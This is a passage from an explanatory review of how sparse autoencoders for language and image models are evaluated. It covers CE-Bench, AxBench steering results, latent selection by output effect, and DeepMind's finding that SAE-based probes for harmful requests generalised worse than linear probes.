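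Some disagreement is unavoidable because the reference score varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 in Chanin's audit. If the real scores of the SAEs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise has one of $\sigma$, even a perfect measure would have an expected correlation with the noisy scores of only about

$$r_{\max} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.004$ this limit is 0.98, but with $s = 0.004$ it is 0.71. The 48 SAEs differ in width, L0 and architecture, so their real spread is probably well above the noise, and noise alone can't explain the disagreement. Noise matters more when ranking architectures at one width, where SAEBench often found the scores hard to tell apart.

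Agreement with a reference also does not prove that either score is right. Suppose CE-Bench correlates at 0.7 with the reference, and the reference correlates at 0.7 with true interpretability. CE-Bench's correlation with true interpretability could then be anywhere from about 0 to 1, depending on whether CE-Bench agrees with the reference where the reference is accurate or where it is wrong.

CE-Bench and the reference scores could plausibly share errors, since a judge that always answers "no" may inflate the reference scores of sparse SAEs, and CE-Bench rewards sparsity directly through $S$. Adding $S$ raised the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. Gulko and colleagues don't report the correlation for $S$ alone, which would show how much the stories add. They recommend using CE-Bench as a quick filter during development and alongside other metrics in a final evaluation.

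### SAEs for image models

Reconstruction error and L0 apply to image models unchanged, but tests of what latents mean have to be redesigned. RAVEL can test a city's country and language separately, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that a visual equivalent often needs images that differ in only one attribute. One benchmark it describes avoids the need for such images by making collages of distinct objects and checking whether each kind of object has a latent that fires when the object is present.

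*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares several types of SAE on two image models, DINOv2 and CLIP. It uses the category tree of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to measure whether a latent captures a broader class such as "dog" instead of a single breed. On DINOv2, reconstruction error for unfamiliar kinds of images fell similarly for every type of SAE as more latents were active. The researchers also trained classifiers on the latents and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images. Accuracy held up across a range of SAE settings with DINOv2, but fell with CLIP when the SAEs were very sparse. The best setting therefore depends on the image model, much as SAEBench's rankings differ between Pythia and Gemma.

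*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) tests TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on CLIP and DINO. It computes the standard reconstruction measures with 64 active latents for every SAE, so L0 can't explain differences between them. However, the TopK SAE and one of the Matryoshka variants were trained without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which may have worsened their results.

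### AxBench: SAEs against prompting and labelled data

SAEBench and CE-Bench mostly compare SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it.

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept comes with a latent that supposedly represents it. The main dataset has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain it. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions, while the Gemma models' normal answers served as negatives. The detection test adds harder negatives that use a related word in another sense.

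Several of the competing methods learn one direction from these texts. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts:

$$w = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha w$$

Projecting an activation onto $w$ detects the concept, and adding $\alpha w$ steers the model towards it. Steering with an SAE works the same way, with the latent's decoder direction in place of $w$. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which instead trains a direction for detection and steering together.

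In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions for each concept at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions determine the best strength and the other five determine the score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

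Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't answer the question therefore scores 0.

These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
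| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The lowest possible nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers scored above zero on all three ratings. Prompting did far better and needs no access to the model's activations. Difference in means also beat the SAEs, though only on 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. Linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than SAEs, so not every supervised direction beats SAEs at steering.

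Using labelled texts to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Many descriptions evidently didn't match their latents, or another latent represented the described concept better. The mismatch puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn the described concept from examples, while the SAE must use a latent that may represent something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to focus on particular tokens. But using labelled texts to choose latents didn't improve steering, and simple word counts detected concepts about as well as the better-chosen latents.

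### Selecting latents by their effect

A latent that detects a concept need not make the model express it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore proposed selecting latents by what they do to the output. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours, by passing it through the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure

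$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

For example, a latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2 fired on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. In random samples of latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high output scores occurred mainly in the last third of each model. They were rare among latents that favoured the same tokens they fired on.

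The team repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents above a minimum output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
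| LoRA, as reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original AxBench scores. The filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered run. The rest of the gain came from repeating the test, perhaps because of different instructions or variation in the judge's ratings. At layer 31, repeating the test added 0.247, which is more than the filtered SAE's lead of 0.069 over ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 might also have improved if retested.

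The averages also cover different concepts. Those for ReFT-r1 and prompting include every concept, while the filtered SAE average includes only concepts whose latents passed the filter. The latent for a particular concept that someone wants to steer towards may not have passed. Arad and colleagues have good evidence that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs match supervised methods, and prompting remains far ahead.

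In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) started from labelled data instead. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best 50 matches for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to explain much of the improvement. But prompting also scored higher with these labels than with Neuronpedia's, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are easier concepts. The method also loses one advantage of SAEs, which is that they can be trained and searched without labelled data.

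*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour often aren't the best for steering, and that related latents produced by feature splitting can work about as well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the positions of neighbouring decoder directions partly predict how strongly a latent must be amplified, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.55. The prediction was weaker in late layers.

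### Which SAE, or whether to use one

SAEBench is for choosing among SAEs, while AxBench tests whether an SAE is the right tool for a particular job. A high rank on SAEBench doesn't show that an SAE is better than other methods, because the benchmark includes only a few of them, such as PCA, for reference. If a new SAE raised the best SAE steering score from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, it would lead every other SAE by a wide margin, but someone who could get 0.9 by writing a prompt would still have no reason to use it.

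AxBench doesn't show which SAE to choose either. It tested only Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a Matryoshka SAE would steer better. It also uses only concepts specified in advance, so it doesn't test whether an SAE can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, which is one of the main reasons to train an SAE without labels.

### DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted evidence that they were useful for a practical task. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The test set used different jailbreaks and sources of requests from the training set. It also included prompts that looked harmful but had harmless purposes,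 such as requests to repeat a text in capitals. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team expected probes on a few latents to generalise better to such different data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Single latents couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did, but they performed clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that reconstruction lost information. A probe trained on the output of the original SAEs lost 0.002 AUC on familiar data but 0.048 on new data.

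The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before comparing the probes, and the fix also helped the ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour. They also advised researchers to spend less effort improving sparsity-fidelity curves and more fixing known faults, and cited Matryoshka SAEs' progress on absorption as an encouraging example. DeepMind's work on SAEs continued, and Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who contributed to the post, later published *Gemma Scope 2*.

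Samuel Marks, who helped introduce SHIFT, disputed what the probing result shows about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they use only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one reason for the change of priorities. SAEs had also failed other practical tests, faults such as absorption had emerged, and the few successes seemed narrow. He also took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

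Marks thinks a fairer test would use cases where no labelled data isolates the unwanted cue, and let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. The 2024 version of SCR with a language-model judge came closer to this than SAEBench's version.
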